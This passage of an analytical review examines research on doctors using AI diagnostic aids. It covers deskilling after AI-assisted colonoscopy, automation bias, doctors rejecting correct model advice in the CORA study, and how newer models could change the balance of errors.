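The 2025 colonoscopy study did involve real patients, though not a language model. After doctors got used to AI, their adenoma detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. The rate actually fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. This isn't quite a decline in accuracy, because the rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as how many adenomas the doctors miss.

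That is the main weakness of comparing two periods. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, and their skill never changes. The overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% if the share of older patients dropped from about 54% to 30%. A shift that large would be easy to notice, but several smaller changes could combine to lower the rate. Once a clinic has AI, doctors might use it for the patients they consider most at risk and examine the rest without it. Different staff or shorter examinations could also contribute.

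A comparison group of doctors who never used the AI would rule out many of these explanations, and a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without it for several months would rule out more. *Augmentation or erosion* treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing. That seems fair, although van Zyl regards the finding as the clearest real-world demonstration of the effect.

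If the loss of skill is real, it makes a doctor less able to challenge a program's advice. She is less likely to reach the right diagnosis by herself, so she has less reason to question a wrong one. She may also doubt her own judgment more when it differs from the program's. Van Zyl suggests that both could happen to psychologists, and adds that trainees who use AI from the beginning may never learn to form their own hypotheses. These claims are plausible extensions of research in other fields rather than findings about psychologists.

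The usual measure of deference could miss this kind of decline. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 100 cases. A doctor would be right on her own in 70 of them and keeps her correct answer in 45, so she gives up 25 correct judgments. Some years later, she would be right on her own in only 50 and, deferring at the same rate, keeps her correct answer in 32. She now gives up only 18 correct judgments, which looks like an improvement, but her final answer is wrong in 68 cases instead of 55. Researchers would have to test doctors periodically without the program to detect the decline.

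### When rejecting advice costs more

Studies of automation bias concentrate on people accepting wrong advice, but doctors also err when they reject correct advice. This was the more common error in Chanda's study, where doctors failed to adopt CORA's correct answer 61 times and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one 17 times. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right in 87.5% of decisions rather than 82.6% (calculated from the study's figures).

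Even the doctors' scepticism about the passages did not help them overall, though Chanda and colleagues write that it served them well when they judged the evidence unsupportive. In 75 of those cases, either the doctor or CORA was right at first, but not both, and CORA was right in 50. Doctors kept 23 of their 25 correct answers because they rejected most of the advice, including 33 of CORA's 50 correct answers. This resembles what Dawes, Faust and Meehl found about experts who overrule formulas.

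Other trials also suggest that doctors miss much of the benefit a good model could give them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The review concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and calls this the only randomized trial on the question. But Everett and colleagues later used the same cases with a model set up to work with doctors, and found clear gains.

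Doctors also did better with GPT-4 in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosed them. Bokov and colleagues note that the doctors using GPT-4 took longer to answer.

These results do not justify always following a model. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough relevant material, fewer than half of those they had collected. CORA may be less accurate on the rest, and a doctor can't assume that its search will find enough material on her patient's problem. The results also give every mistake equal weight. If accepting a wrong answer did about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the 17 would outweigh the 61.

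The balance also depends on the model, and all of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Study | Model | Model released | Participants tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 | March 2023 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
| Trial in Pakistan | GPT-4o | May 2024 | June to August 2025 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | GPT-4 (used to prepare the cases) | March 2023 | August to September 2025 |
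| Chanda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | Between June and August 2026 |

When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with GPT-5, a stronger model from August 2025, it answered 93% of their multiple-choice questions correctly. At that rate, it would make roughly half as many mistakes as Llama 4 Scout made in the study. If doctors resisted those mistakes as often as before, wrong advice would lead them to give up about half as many correct answers. Their unnecessary rejections of correct advice, already the larger problem, would then exceed those losses by an even wider margin. But a better model's mistakes may be harder to recognise, and doctors who rarely see one may stop looking. Researchers can test the first possibility in trials with planted errors, but to test the second they would need to follow the same doctors for months or years.
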